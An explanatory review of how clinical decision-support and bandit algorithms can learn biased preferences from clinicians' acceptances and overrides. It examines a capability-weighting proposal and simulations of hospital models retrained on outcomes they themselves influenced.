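Trying each arm equally often brings their shares of past choices closer together. From starting counts of 100 and 10, the two expected rewards become equal after 170 trials of each arm, since 0.4 × 270 = 0.6 × 180. After 1,000 trials of each, they are about 0.21 and 0.29, so the better arm has the higher expected reward. The gap is smaller than the true one because each arm has only about half of the choices. With K arms, the gap shrinks to about 1/K of its true size, so learning takes longer. The regret still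 grows only logarithmically with time, and Faw and colleagues prove that even an algorithm that knows f could not do much better.

This guarantee requires that the same f apply to every arm and change smoothly with the arm's share, and that the true values stay fixed. The algorithm must be given the number of rounds in advance, and Faw and colleagues are not sure that any algorithm can succeed without it. There must also be enough rounds to overcome the initial head start. Their theorem covers starting counts only up to the order of the logarithm of the product of the number of rounds and the number of arms, which is about 15 for two arms and a million rounds. A treatment that a department has already used thousands of times would be far outside this range, though the theorem does not specify the constant factor. In their simulations, a large enough head start also made the algorithm fail,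 but longer runs could overcome larger head starts.

Equal trials also can't correct a preference that doesn't depend on how often clinicians use each treatment. If the acceptance rates in the earlier invented example stay at 80% for A and 50% for B regardless of use, the gap of 0.3 exceeds the second threshold of 1/4. The elimination algorithm would then almost certainly drop B, the better recommendation, by the end of the second round.

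### From hiring to prescribing

Faw and colleagues made their model for hiring, and applying it to clinicians is an inference. It is plausible that a doctor accepts a drug she has prescribed hundreds of times more readily than one she has prescribed twice. But there are several differences:

- Practice can make a treatment work better. A surgeon who has done an operation many times may do it more safely, in which case its true value rises with use and her preference for it is partly correct.
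- The model gives every past choice equal weight, however old. Faw and colleagues acknowledge that real committees have a limited size, and suggest counting only recent hires in future work. Clinicians also change jobs and forget.
- Choosing an arm in the model always leads to a hire, whereas clinicians can override a recommendation. If a system shows A and B equally often and clinicians accept them 80% and 50% of the time, A still gets 62% of the acceptances.
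- The observed reward is always proportional to the true value, so it contains some information about which arm is better. Acceptance may contain none if clinicians can't tell which treatment works better.

The last difference matters most. Faw and colleagues point out that no algorithm can succeed if the feedback is unrelated to the true value.

### Ratings that follow earlier ratings

Familiarity can also spread from one person to another. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects*, cite experiments in which people gave higher ratings after seeing that others had done so. A decision-support screen could have a similar effect if it told doctors how many of their colleagues had accepted a recommendation. Xu and colleagues model the feedback on an option as

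feedback = α · h + (1 − α) · r + noise,

where h is the option's past rating, r is its true value to the user, and α is the strength of the herding effect, between 0 and 1.

As an invented example, let α = 0.5. A familiar treatment has a past rating of 4.5 and a true value of 3, and an unfamiliar one has a past rating of 2 and a true value of 4. The expected feedback is 3.75 for the familiar treatment and 3 for the unfamiliar one, so the worse treatment ranks higher.

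Xu and colleagues propose an algorithm that treats the past rating as one more feature of the option. It estimates α together with the user's preferences, then ranks options by their estimated true value instead of their expected rating. They tested it over 50,000 rounds on artificial data and on data from four sources, including MovieLens and Yelp. The regret of two standard contextual bandits that did not account for herding kept growing in proportion to time, while the new algorithm's regret leveled off. However, they used the real ratings only to estimate the features and preferences and generated the feedback itself from their formula, so the tests show that the correction works if the formula is right.

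The correction also depends on learning α. Xu and colleagues prove that regret grows in proportion to time if the uncertainty about α never shrinks enough. This could happen if the option's other features completely predicted its past ratings, because it would then be impossible to tell from the data which of the two had influenced people. Their bound on regret also contains the factor 1/(1 − α), which rises from 2 when α is 0.5 to 10 when α is 0.9.

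In these experiments, each option's past rating was a fixed average. If it were a running average of the feedback, herding would correct itself, because the average would settle where h = αh + (1 − α)r, which means h = r for any α below 1. But the correction could take a very long time, because an initial error shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−α) after n ratings. Halving the error takes four times as many ratings when α is 0.5, and about a thousand times as many when α is 0.9. The correction also requires people to keep rating the option, which they can't do once a bandit has stopped showing it.

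### When the person is still learning

In the models above, people's feedback reflects the true value, however imperfectly. But clinicians may still be finding out which treatment is better, especially if one of them is new. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning which option is best. In each round the person proposes an arm, and the robot then pulls that arm or a different one. The person sees the reward, but the robot sees only the person's proposals.

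If the person already knows which arm is best and only makes occasional mistakes, the robot can easily help by pulling whichever arm the person has proposed most often. Suppose a person proposes the better of two arms 60% of the time and the worse one 40% of the time. Chan and colleagues' bound implies that the robot will pull the worse arm no more than about 50 times on average, however long the process continues.

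The same strategy can fail permanently if the person is still learning which option is better. A doctor may try a better new treatment on one patient, see it fail and go back to the familiar one. A system that recommends her most frequent choice will soon recommend the familiar treatment, and neither will get more evidence about the new one. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can get stuck on the worse option with a probability greater than zero, so the average regret doesn't shrink to zero.

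One remedy is for the robot to explore on the person's behalf. It keeps pulling every arm on a schedule, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the person's most frequent choice. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret then goes to zero, provided that the person most often proposes the arm with the best results so far. This result depends on the robot making the final choice. A clinician can override a recommendation to try the new treatment, and then she learns nothing about it. There are also clinical objections to exploration itself.

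Chan and colleagues tested assistance on simulated people who each chose among four arms for 50 rounds. A robot with the correct model of how the person learned reduced regret for all four kinds of imperfect learner. A robot that assumed the person already knew the best arm usually left them worse off than no help. The easiest people to help were those whose choices revealed the most about their results, even if they performed badly alone. For example, someone who repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure never settles on the best arm, but the robot can infer from each choice how the last one turned out. A clinician's acceptance is much less informative if it reflects habit.

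Chan's simulated people perceive their results correctly, but people with confirmation bias tend to discount results that contradict their beliefs. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models this bias by assuming that a person always recognizes a success but is less likely to register a failure the more she believes in the option. The probability that she registers a failure is at most C(1 − belief)^p, where p is greater than 1. With invented values of C = 1 and p = 2, she registers at most 25% of an option's failures if she expects it to succeed half the time, and at most 1% if she expects it to succeed 90% of the time.

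Biechy and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on her initial beliefs, such a person may choose a worse option forever, even if she explores by Thompson sampling. Her expected regret therefore grows in proportion to time. Nothing in her acceptances would lead a bandit that learned from them to recommend another option.

### Choices alone do not separate values from errors

A system can't tell from behaviour alone which acceptances reflect good judgement and which reflect habit, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which is everything that leads from those wants to actions, including skill, bias and fatigue. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would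 produce that behaviour from that reward function.

The doctor in the earlier example who keeps dismissing allergy warnings may be careful or tired. Mathematically, she could also want the opposite of what a sensible doctor wants and always do whatever serves her wishes worst. All three explanations can predict exactly the same behavior. More observations would not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows how she would act in every situation.

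Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. The perverse doctor is about as simple to describe as the sensible one, since a short program can reverse both her wants and her planner. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as the claim that a person wants to do exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of human values and biases is more complex than these.

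An observer therefore needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Singh and colleagues make such an assumption in their acceptance formula, where the better a recommendation is compared with a clinician's usual course, the more likely the clinician is to accept it.

Some of these assumptions are easy to make in medicine. Any hospital will assume that its doctors don't want to cause allergic reactions, which rules out the perverse doctor but doesn't distinguish the careful doctor from the tired one. The theorem also covers only what can be inferred from choices, whereas a hospital can measure whether patients had reactions. It still has to decide how to weigh different outcomes.

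Biechy and colleagues show that the problem can arise from an ordinary, constant misperception. Suppose a doctor recognizes every success but counts half of all failures as successes. She then sees success rates of 75% and 85% for treatments that help 50% and 70% of patients. An unbiased doctor whose treatments helped 75% and 85% of patients would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on the choices can tell the two doctors apart better than guessing.

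They also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by making an option fail repeatedly and watching whether the person abandons it. No hospital could do this to patients, and the test gives no information about some constant biases. It is an open question whether passive observation can detect the bias.

Even exact knowledge of a bias may bring only modest gains. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a robot helping an overly risk-averse person whose bias it knew exactly. When the risky option was better, the robot's help raised the average return from 82.0 to 84.1, a difference that was not statistically significant, while an unbiased algorithm earned 100.4. When the safe option was better, the help lowered the return from 161.4 to 159.2, because the person's caution had been an advantage.

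### Assumptions that would stop the drift

Acceptance alone could stop preference drift if two conditions held. Clinicians would have to accept the better treatment more often once both were equally familiar, and the system would have to keep every serious option in use long enough for clinicians to become equally familiar with them all. Suppose B is the better treatment but clinicians accept A more often. If A's lead came entirely from past use, B's acceptance rate would overtake A's as clinicians gained experience with B. If clinicians still preferred A after using both equally, more feedback of the same kind would only confirm that preference.

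Asking more clinicians may not help either. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) consider evaluators who are reliable in some situations and biased in others. Suppose that, for one kind of patient, six in ten clinicians favor A and four in ten favor B. The responses would be the same whether the majority or the minority were right, so no way of averaging them can distinguish the two cases. Any algorithm that relies on the responses alone can therefore have regret that grows in proportion to time. Ghasemi and Crowley also show that the median, a common protection against unreliable ratings, does worse than a simple baseline when most evaluators are biased.

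Their solution is to check a random fraction p of decisions against the truth. The algorithm uses these audits to learn which evaluators to trust in which situations, and gives their feedback more weight. In simulations, it recovered the right answer even when 80% of the evaluators were biased. Part of the regret is proportional to 1/√p, so auditing one decision in 100 instead of one in 25 doubles that part. Another part still grows linearly with time, at a rate set by the amount of bias the algorithm treats as acceptable.

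In a hospital, the audit would be an outcome check, which tests a learned preference against what later happened to patients. Audits need only be better than chance at showing whether an evaluator is reliable, but the theorem also assumes that each result arrives in the same round and that decisions are selected for audit at random. Patient outcomes often take months, and hospitals may find it easier to follow some patients than others.

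## The argument that overrides can suppress correct advice

Singh and colleagues worry about suppression bias, in which correct but difficult recommendations disappear because clinicians who cannot carry them out reject them. Averaging clinicians' responses can't reveal that the majority is wrong, so they propose giving more weight to the responses of more capable clinicians.

*Learning from Disagreement* is a proposal with no trial, simulation or analysis of real overrides, and its figures are illustrative. No validation appears to have come out between its publication in April 2026 and early December. Its lead authors, Singh and Gupta, also have a commercial interest because they run Altitude, a venture-backed company building a platform to improve clinicians' performance, starting with nurse practitioners. STAT News reported in *As more nurses deliver primary care* (2025) that the company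 had raised $5.4 million.

### The heart-failure case

The central example concerns sodium–glucose cotransporter-2 (SGLT2) inhibitors, drugs that guidelines recommend for heart failure. A system advises primary-care clinicians to start one. Of 50 clinicians, 35 lack the confidence to do so and refer the patient to a cardiologist, while the other 15 accept. Singh and colleagues assume that the drug is the better choice. Their argument then runs as follows:

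1. An override expresses a preference. A clinician who refers the patient ranks referral above starting the drug.
2. The reliability of that preference depends on the clinician's capability in the field concerned.
3. Difficult recommendations draw many overrides from clinicians with low capability.
4. A system that counts all responses equally will therefore learn that referral is better, and stop recommending the drug.
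5. To avoid this, the system must estimate the value of each action and the capability of each clinician together.

Surveys give some support to the claim that clinicians avoid treatments they don't feel able to start. In *Barriers to prescribing and insurance approval of SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure*, a study in Jordan, 61.2% of 214 treating physicians agreed that these drugs should be started early, but only 34.7% felt fully confident starting one without consulting a cardiologist. Physicians in the public sector also often mentioned their own legal liability and the risk that insurers would refuse authorization as obstacles.

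A US survey, *Differences in provider approach to initiating and titrating guideline directed medical therapy*, found a smaller gap in confidence. General physicians rated their confidence in managing heart-failure drugs at 7.35 out of 10 on average, and cardiologists rated theirs at 8.95. *Barriers to SGLT2 inhibitor prescribing in primary care* (Dattani, Purssell and colleagues, 2026) describes uptake in England as variable despite national guidelines. None of these findings measure clinicians' skill or how they respond to software.

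A clinician who overrides advice because she lacks confidence may also be right to do so. If she can't safely manage the drug, her patient may be better off with a cardiologist. The model excludes this possibility because it gives an action the same value no matter who carries it out.

Even so, the system shouldn't necessarily stop recommending the drug. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider a decision-maker who, much like the 15 and the 35, either always follows the advice or always keeps to usual practice. They show that the best advice is then the best treatment, however unlikely the decision-maker is to follow it.

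For the 35, Singh and colleagues recommend support. The system would show the same recommendation along with the patient's kidney function and potassium level, a starting dose, and a date for the next blood test. It would show less of this as a clinician gained experience.

### Five causes of an override

Singh and colleagues distinguish five causes, and lack of capability is only one of them. The table gives an example of each cause and a correction that would fit it.

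| Cause | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The patient has a problem that is not in the record | The system's description of the patient |
| Clinical judgement | The clinician thinks another treatment suits this patient better | The reward model |
| Workflow | The clinic can't arrange the follow-up blood tests | The clinic's arrangements, and neither model |
| Protocol | Local rules allow only cardiologists to start the drug | The system's record of local rules |
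| Capability | The clinician doesn't feel able to start the drug | The estimate of her capability, and the support she gets |

Singh and colleagues give judgement overrides full weight when training the reward model, capability overrides reduced weight and workflow overrides none. They give capability overrides full weight in the separate model of clinicians' capability.

Clinicians rarely state the cause, so the system has to infer it. Singh and colleagues suggest four clues:

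- how far the clinician's alternative departs from the recommendation
- whether she regularly overrides advice in this field
- whether highly capable colleagues accept the same advice
- any reason she gives, such as "not comfortable initiating"

These clues can mislead. Referring the patient is a large departure from the recommendation, whether the clinician lacked confidence or correctly saw that the patient needed a specialist. A doctor who has good reason to reject a certain kind of advice will also reject it regularly, and could get a low capability score despite being right.

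Comparing a clinician with capable colleagues requires knowing which colleagues are capable. The classifier therefore depends on the capability model and the reward model, and both depend on the classifier. Singh and colleagues propose updating the classifier less often than the other two and initializing it with clinicians' stated reasons and some hand-labelled examples. They acknowledge they have not shown that the three together would reach a stable solution.

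### Weighting responses by capability

Each clinician has a capability score κ, between 0 and 1, for each field of medicine. The weight on her responses is

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

The constant β₀ is positive, so even the least capable clinician has some influence, and β₁ determines how much extra influence capability brings.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman had already let reliability vary with both the person and the question in RLHF, in *The Expertise Problem* (2022), although Singh and colleagues present this as an innovation. They simulated four teachers, each expert in a different part of a task. Always asking the most expert teacher, instead of one picked at random, raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 in a walking task. In a pole-balancing task it rose from 396 to 756, though results varied widely between runs. The algorithm was given each teacher's true expertise, which Daniels-Koch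 and Freedman note would not be possible with real people. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) goes further with an algorithm that chooses when to ask and which teacher to ask.

#### How large the weights must be

In the heart-failure case, the 35 clinicians who reject the drug have a κ of about 0.2. Singh and colleagues conclude that weighting recovers the right answer, but they give no values for β₀ and β₁ or for the capability of the 15 who accept. Suppose those 15 have a κ of 0.9, an invented figure. In a simple weighted vote, the drug wins if

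15 × (β₀ + 0.9β₁) > 35 × (β₀ + 0.2β₁),

which requires β₁ to be more than about 3.1 times β₀.

The equations in *Learning from Disagreement* appear to apply the weight β twice, which would lower the threshold. β first multiplies the difference in value between two actions in the formula for a clinician's choice. It then multiplies each response's contribution to the training objective. When the two actions look about equally good, each response has an effective weight of β², so the drug ranks higher if β₁ is more than about 0.9 times β₀.

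| β₁ (with β₀ = 1) | Weight counted once: accept vs reject | Weight counted twice: accept vs reject |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.8 vs 38.5 | 31.5 vs 42.4 |
| 1 | 28.5 vs 42.0 | 54.2 vs 50.4 |
| 4 | 69.0 vs 63.0 | 317.4 vs 113.4 |

So the remedy can work, but not for every choice of weights. When β₀ and β₁ are equal, whether it works depends on a detail of the implementation. With these capability scores, and if the weight counts once, one accepting clinician can count for no more than 4.5 rejecting ones. In that case, if 41 of the 50 clinicians rejected the drug, no values of β₀ and β₁ would let the nine acceptances outweigh the rejections.

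#### Random errors and shared errors

A deeper problem is that the formula for a clinician's choice rules out the situation it is meant to correct, in which 70% of clinicians reject the better option. If the drug is better than referral and β is positive, every clinician has a more than 50% chance of accepting the drug. Low capability only brings that chance closer to 50%. So even a system that counted all clinicians equally would eventually rank the drug first.

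Crowdsourcing researchers often make the same assumption. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models in which an unreliable person's comparisons are nearly random and so get little weight. But 35 clinicians who all avoid the same drug for the same reason are not making random errors.

Other models allow for people who are usually wrong. One is CrowdBT, which Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) describe in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*. A person with qualification η prefers option i to option j with probability

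η · σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − η) · σ(sⱼ − sᵢ),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the options' scores. As an invented example, let the drug score 3 points more than referral, so that a perfectly qualified clinician (η = 1) would choose it 95% of the time. A clinician with an η of 0.2 would choose it only 23% of the time. This can produce the rejection rates in the heart-failure case.

Bugakova and colleagues propose a different model for people who react to something irrelevant, such as which option is on the left of the screen. The model assumes that each answer depends on either the options' quality or the irrelevant feature, and it estimates how much each person responds to that feature. A clinical system could treat the difficulty of a recommendation as the irrelevant feature. However, designers would need to know in advance that difficulty does not affect the right answer, and it may do so if a treatment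 is riskier when inexperienced clinicians provide it.

### How a wrong majority can look capable

The calculations above took the capability scores as given. In practice, the system would have to estimate them along with the value of each action, which Singh and colleagues do by alternating two steps:

1. Hold the reward model fixed, and score each clinician by how well it predicts her responses. Good prediction means high capability.
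2. Hold the capability scores fixed, and refit the reward model with the new weights.

The system repeats these steps until the results stabilize. But a clinician's score depends on how closely she agrees with a reward model that itself learned from clinicians.

Suppose the system begins by weighting all clinicians equally, as Singh and colleagues suggest for the first four to eight weeks. With 35 clinicians against 15, the reward model learns to rate referral higher. It then predicts the responses of the 35 well and those of the 15 badly, so the 35 look capable. If their scores became 0.9 and those of the 15 became 0.2, with β₀ and β₁ both equal to 1 (again invented numbers), the majority's share of the total weight would rise from 70% to 79%, reinforcing the mistake in the next round.

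In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2013) analyze a closely related procedure. Workers answer many yes-or-no questions, and each worker has a fixed probability of being right. The algorithm alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the workers' abilities. Gao and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, its estimates approach either the true answers or their exact opposites, with an error rate that falls exponentially with the number of workers. Telling the two apart requires the workers to be right more than half the time on average.

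Suppose that 35 clinicians are right 30% of the time and 15 are right 90% of the time, for an average accuracy of 48%. Their responses can be explained equally well by reversing which answers are assumed to be correct, which makes the 35 right 70% of the time and the 15 right only 10% of the time. The average is then 52%, so the algorithm picks this explanation and rates the majority as capable even though they are usually wrong.

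Gao and Zhou construct a case in which most workers guess at random, so majority voting fails, but the method still finds the right answers. They also warn that it is more sensitive than majority voting to errors in its assumptions, one of which is that a person is equally reliable on every question. A clinician who handles most heart-failure decisions well but avoids SGLT2 inhibitors would get a high score for heart failure as a whole, and her overrides of advice to prescribe them would count heavily.

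Singh and colleagues argue that the value of an action can be estimated separately from the capability of clinicians if clinicians differ enough. In their example, experienced internists override the drug recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career nurse practitioners 80%. They infer that the recommendation is right about 85% of the time and that the nurse practitioners' higher override rates reflect lower capability. This assumes that the internists are right. The same rates could arise if the internists accepted the advice out of habit and the nurse practitioners had good reasons to reject it.

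A system could instead start with credentials and years of experience, which do not depend on the reward model. Singh and colleagues suggest weighting by such proxies as a minimum safeguard. But years of experience can be a misleading measure of expertise. In the US survey, the general physicians had treated heart failure for longer than the cardiologists (an average of 21.6 years against 17.5), but they saw fewer heart failure patients each week and were less confident.

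The definition of capability adds to the circularity. Singh and colleagues divide it into the ability to carry out an action safely and the tendency to aim for the best patient outcomes. They include the second part because an experienced doctor may refer patients out of habit when her organization's payment system never encouraged her to start the drug herself. But a system can't score doctors on this tendency without some independent knowledge of which actions lead to the best outcomes.

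*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about crowdsourcing. When reliable raters may be a minority, a dishonest group could imitate their pattern of ratings while favoring different items, so some trusted ratings from outside the crowd are needed.

### The check against patient outcomes

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the two models could settle on any internally consistent answer, including one that reflects clinicians' collective bias. Their solution is to check outcomes in data that the system did not use for training. If the actions the reward model rates highest are associated with worse outcomes, the developers reject the model and start again with stronger initial assumptions about who is capable.

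Patients' outcomes can provide a check on the model that doesn't depend on clinicians' opinions. But a failed check shows only that something is wrong, not what. If the new assumptions again favor clinicians who share the model's mistake, the next model may repeat it.

The check also has to establish what caused the outcomes. Suppose that clinicians mostly give the drug to frailer patients, and that the risks of hospital admission are as follows (all numbers invented):

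| | Drug | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients admitted | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Robust patients admitted | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| All patients admitted | 26 of 100 (26%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The drug lowers the risk of hospital admission for both frail and robust patients, yet patients who get it enter hospital more often overall. A reward model that wrongly preferred referral would therefore pass a check that compared only overall admission rates. If the drug and referral groups each had equal numbers of frail and robust patients, the admission rates would be 20% for the drug and 27.5% for referral, and the model would fail the check.

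Singh and colleagues therefore consider causal inference necessary. They mention matching or reweighting patients to make the two groups comparable, and other methods for cases where a patient's condition and treatment influence each other over time. But matching and reweighting can correct only for recorded differences. If doctors judge frailty by eye and never write it down, the comparison remains misleading.

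Outcomes may also be missing because patients change insurers or get care elsewhere, and slow declines are harder to detect in records than deaths or hospital admissions. Singh and colleagues warn that the check is therefore weakest for gradual deterioration, one of the main things good long-term care should prevent.

### Expert bias, automatic acceptance and lost advice

Even accurate capability scores would leave other problems, several of which Singh and colleagues list. Experts may share a bias that comes from their training or local custom, and weighting then amplifies it. In the heart-failure case, the weights let 15 experts outvote 35 colleagues. If the experts were the ones who rejected a good drug out of habit, the same weights would suppress the correct recommendation. Singh and colleagues also warn that if highly rated clinicians treat minority patients differently without a clinical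 reason, the system could learn to do the same.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* analyzes 18,685 comparisons in which 736 clinicians judged the outputs of 13 clinical language models. Models that clinicians often preferred could still have substantial rates of clinically meaningful failures, including harmful or inaccurate answers. The clinicians were judging text rather than treating patients, but the finding is evidence against using expert preference as a proxy for safety.

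The alternating procedure may give a high capability score to a clinician who accepts nearly everything, because her acceptances are easy to predict even though they are uninformative. Singh and colleagues suggest watching for people whose responses hardly vary, and setting the weights cautiously at first. Outcomes could later show whether her acceptances were sound. Lack of variation alone doesn't show that she accepts advice uncritically, because a careful clinician using a very good system would also accept most of its advice.

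Errors are hardest to correct when they stop the system from showing a recommendation, because clinicians can no longer respond to it. Singh and colleagues imagine an organization whose clinicians have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. These clinicians override advice to refer, so the system gives it less often. Some patients who need a cardiologist then go unnoticed, and when they deteriorate, the data don't link this to the missing advice.

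Meanwhile, the usual measures improve. Override rates fall because the system no longer gives the unpopular advice, and the capability scores stabilize. Singh and colleagues elsewhere propose that a low override rate among both more and less capable clinicians is a sign that the system has nearly solved the problem in that field, but suppressing correct advice would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, they recommend comparing the system's advice with clinical guidelines, tracking recommendations it has stopped making, and occasionally reintroducing some of them.

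## Simulations of clinical models retrained on data they have influenced

Checking a learned preference against patients' outcomes works best if the system has not influenced those outcomes. But advice that clinicians follow changes what happens to patients, and a model later trained on those patients' records learns partly from its own effects. Several research groups have simulated this feedback loop with real hospital records. Their models predict outcomes such as death and learn from recorded outcomes rather than from clinicians' decisions to accept or reject advice, so the results are only indirect evidence about systems that learn from those decisions.

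A prediction can lead people to act in ways that make it come true (a self-fulfilling prediction) or keep it from coming true (a self-defeating prediction). *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example of a self-fulfilling prediction. A system predicts that certain cancer patients will do badly, so they get palliative instead of curative treatment. They then do badly, which reinforces the system's prediction.

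### False alarms that come true

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a similar loop in intensive care. They used records of 31,269 stays of at least 48 hours at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients died. No clinicians took part. Instead, a simple rule represented their behavior:

1. The model predicts death or survival for each patient in a new batch.
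2. If it predicts death for a patient who in fact survived, the simulated clinician trusts the prediction with probability γ.
3. If the clinician trusts it, the patient gets palliative care and dies, so the simulation changes the recorded outcome from survival to death.
4. The model learns from the batch, including the changed records.

The opposite error has no effect on the records. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will survive, the patient gets treatment and, by assumption, dies anyway.

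The false positive rate is the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death. Adam and colleagues set the model's threshold, the risk score above which it predicts death, so that this rate started at 0.2. At 10% mortality, 100 of 1,000 patients die and 900 survive, and the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of the survivors. If clinicians trust every prediction, the records will show 280 deaths, nearly two thirds of them false positives.

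#### Why the usual measure of accuracy stayed flat

Researchers usually judge such models by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

When Adam and colleagues updated a logistic regression model about 50 times, assuming clinicians fully trusted its predictions, the false positive rate kept climbing while the AUC remained stable. The AUC depends only on the order of the risk scores, so it doesn't change if everyone's score rises and the order stays the same. But more survivors then cross the threshold and count as false positives.

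The researchers reset the threshold after every update to bring the false positive rate back to 0.2. This failed because they had to measure the rate on records that the model had already altered. To simplify the example, suppose that they used only the latest batch and that the risk scores didn't change. The 180 false alarms now count as deaths, which leaves 720 recorded survivors. To get a rate of 0.2 among these, the new threshold must flag another 144 people. The actual false positive rate is then 324 out of 900, or 36%, and after another round it is 49%. Leaving the threshold unchanged did even more damage.

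The feedback loop doesn't always keep making the model worse. On simple artificial data, performance fell at first but recovered once the model had collected enough correct labels to learn the right pattern.

#### Recent data and frozen models

Adam and colleagues compared several ways of updating the logistic regression model each year. The false positive rate rose fastest when the model took a single small learning step on only the newest batch of data. Refitting the model to the past year's data was also among the worst methods, although earlier research on clean data had recommended it for keeping up with changes at the hospital. The rate rose most slowly when each update used all the data so far, including the records from before the model was in use.

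The simulations also included a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Without the feedback loop, a version updated every year had a much higher AUC than one trained only on the first two years of data. With the loop, the version that was never updated did better. Hospitals therefore face a dilemma, because a model that is never updated becomes outdated, while an updated one may learn to repeat its own mistakes.

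#### Trust and repairs

Simulated clinicians who trusted only 50 to 90% of the predictions slowed the damage. In another test, their trust fell as the model's false positive rate rose, which helped with the XGBoost model but not with the random forest. The simulation measured this rate on the original training data, where the random forest appeared to improve as its threshold rose, so the clinicians trusted it more as it got worse on new patients.

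Adam and colleagues tried three repairs, each of which removed suspect records before an update:

- Dropping every patient whom the model had predicted would die worked best. It came close to an ideal repair that removed exactly the false records.
- Dropping a random selection of recorded deaths, enough to bring the death rate back to its old level, did nearly as well.
- Dropping the predicted deaths about which the model was least confident did worse than dropping deaths at random.

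The first repair's success may be partly specific to these data, because dropping predicted deaths raised the AUC even without a feedback loop.

Software engineers had suggested bandit algorithms as another remedy, since exploration makes the data depend less on the model's existing predictions. Adam and colleagues doubt that clinicians would accept exploration, because it could give two similar patients different predictions.

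### Choosing a model that resists its own errors

The same group studied the problem again in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). In what they call error amplification, a model's mistakes corrupt later labels and each update reinforces the mistakes, until the model is predicting its own outputs. Most of the simulations again assume that clinicians follow every prediction.

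The choice of threshold made a large difference. Developers often pick the threshold with the best F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. On the intensive-care data, that threshold had a false positive rate of 0.19. A stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 0.09, had a slightly lower F1 score at first, but the model's average AUC was higher after the first few years.

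Error amplification harmed more complex models more. At a starting false positive rate of 0.2, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it could fit the false labels more closely. Without error amplification, the same network eventually outperformed logistic regression. Standard methods for limiting overfitting substantially reduced the network's deterioration.

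Frequent updates were significantly worse than occasional ones if old data was discarded, but did no extra harm if it was kept.

Adam and colleagues also simulated people who caught a random half of the false alarms. This protected the model better than a stricter threshold that produced half as many false alarms. But on a credit-risk dataset, none of the three methods they tested for detecting the false labels automatically did better than chance.

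Confirming labels independently removes the need to guess which ones are false. In a simulation, *CogCBR*, a system that screens for neurodegenerative disease from the way people walk, learned from a stream of new patients. It added no wrong labels when it used only cases confirmed by follow-up, compared with about 11 when it used its own confident predictions as labels. However, its predictions did not affect whether anyone had the disease. In intensive care, follow-up would confirm that a patient had died but not that the death was unavoidable.

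### Correct warnings that look false

Error amplification does not cover the case developers hope for, in which a correct warning leads to treatment that saves the patient. The record then shows that a patient with signs of danger survived, and a model that learns from it will treat those signs as less dangerous. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call this a label inversion. They simulated it with data on 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston.

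Vaid and colleagues divided the data into ten periods. They trained a model on one period, changed some outcomes in the next to simulate the model's use, and then retrained it. After each update, they reset the threshold so that the model would detect 90% of deaths. Their main variable was the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that lead clinicians to prevent the outcome. At a rate of 5%, clinicians save one in 20 of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicts.

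| Boston data, 5% effective intervention rate | No influence on outcomes | After one retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Specificity is the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. Most of the decline in specificity came in the first one or two retrainings. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity was 0.48 at an effective intervention rate of 5% and 0.41 at 50%, compared with 0.60 without any influence.

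The simulation also assumed that clinicians would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low risk, and that these patients would die, so successful treatment may not be the only cause of the decline. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining, depending on the conditions.

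One model can also distort another model's training data. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts acute kidney injury. Interventions based on its predictions prevented some kidney injuries and some resulting deaths, which changed the data used to train a later mortality model. At an effective intervention rate of 50%, 185 of 1,074 deaths were missing from that data. The mortality model's specificity dropped from 0.63 to 0.54, while its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

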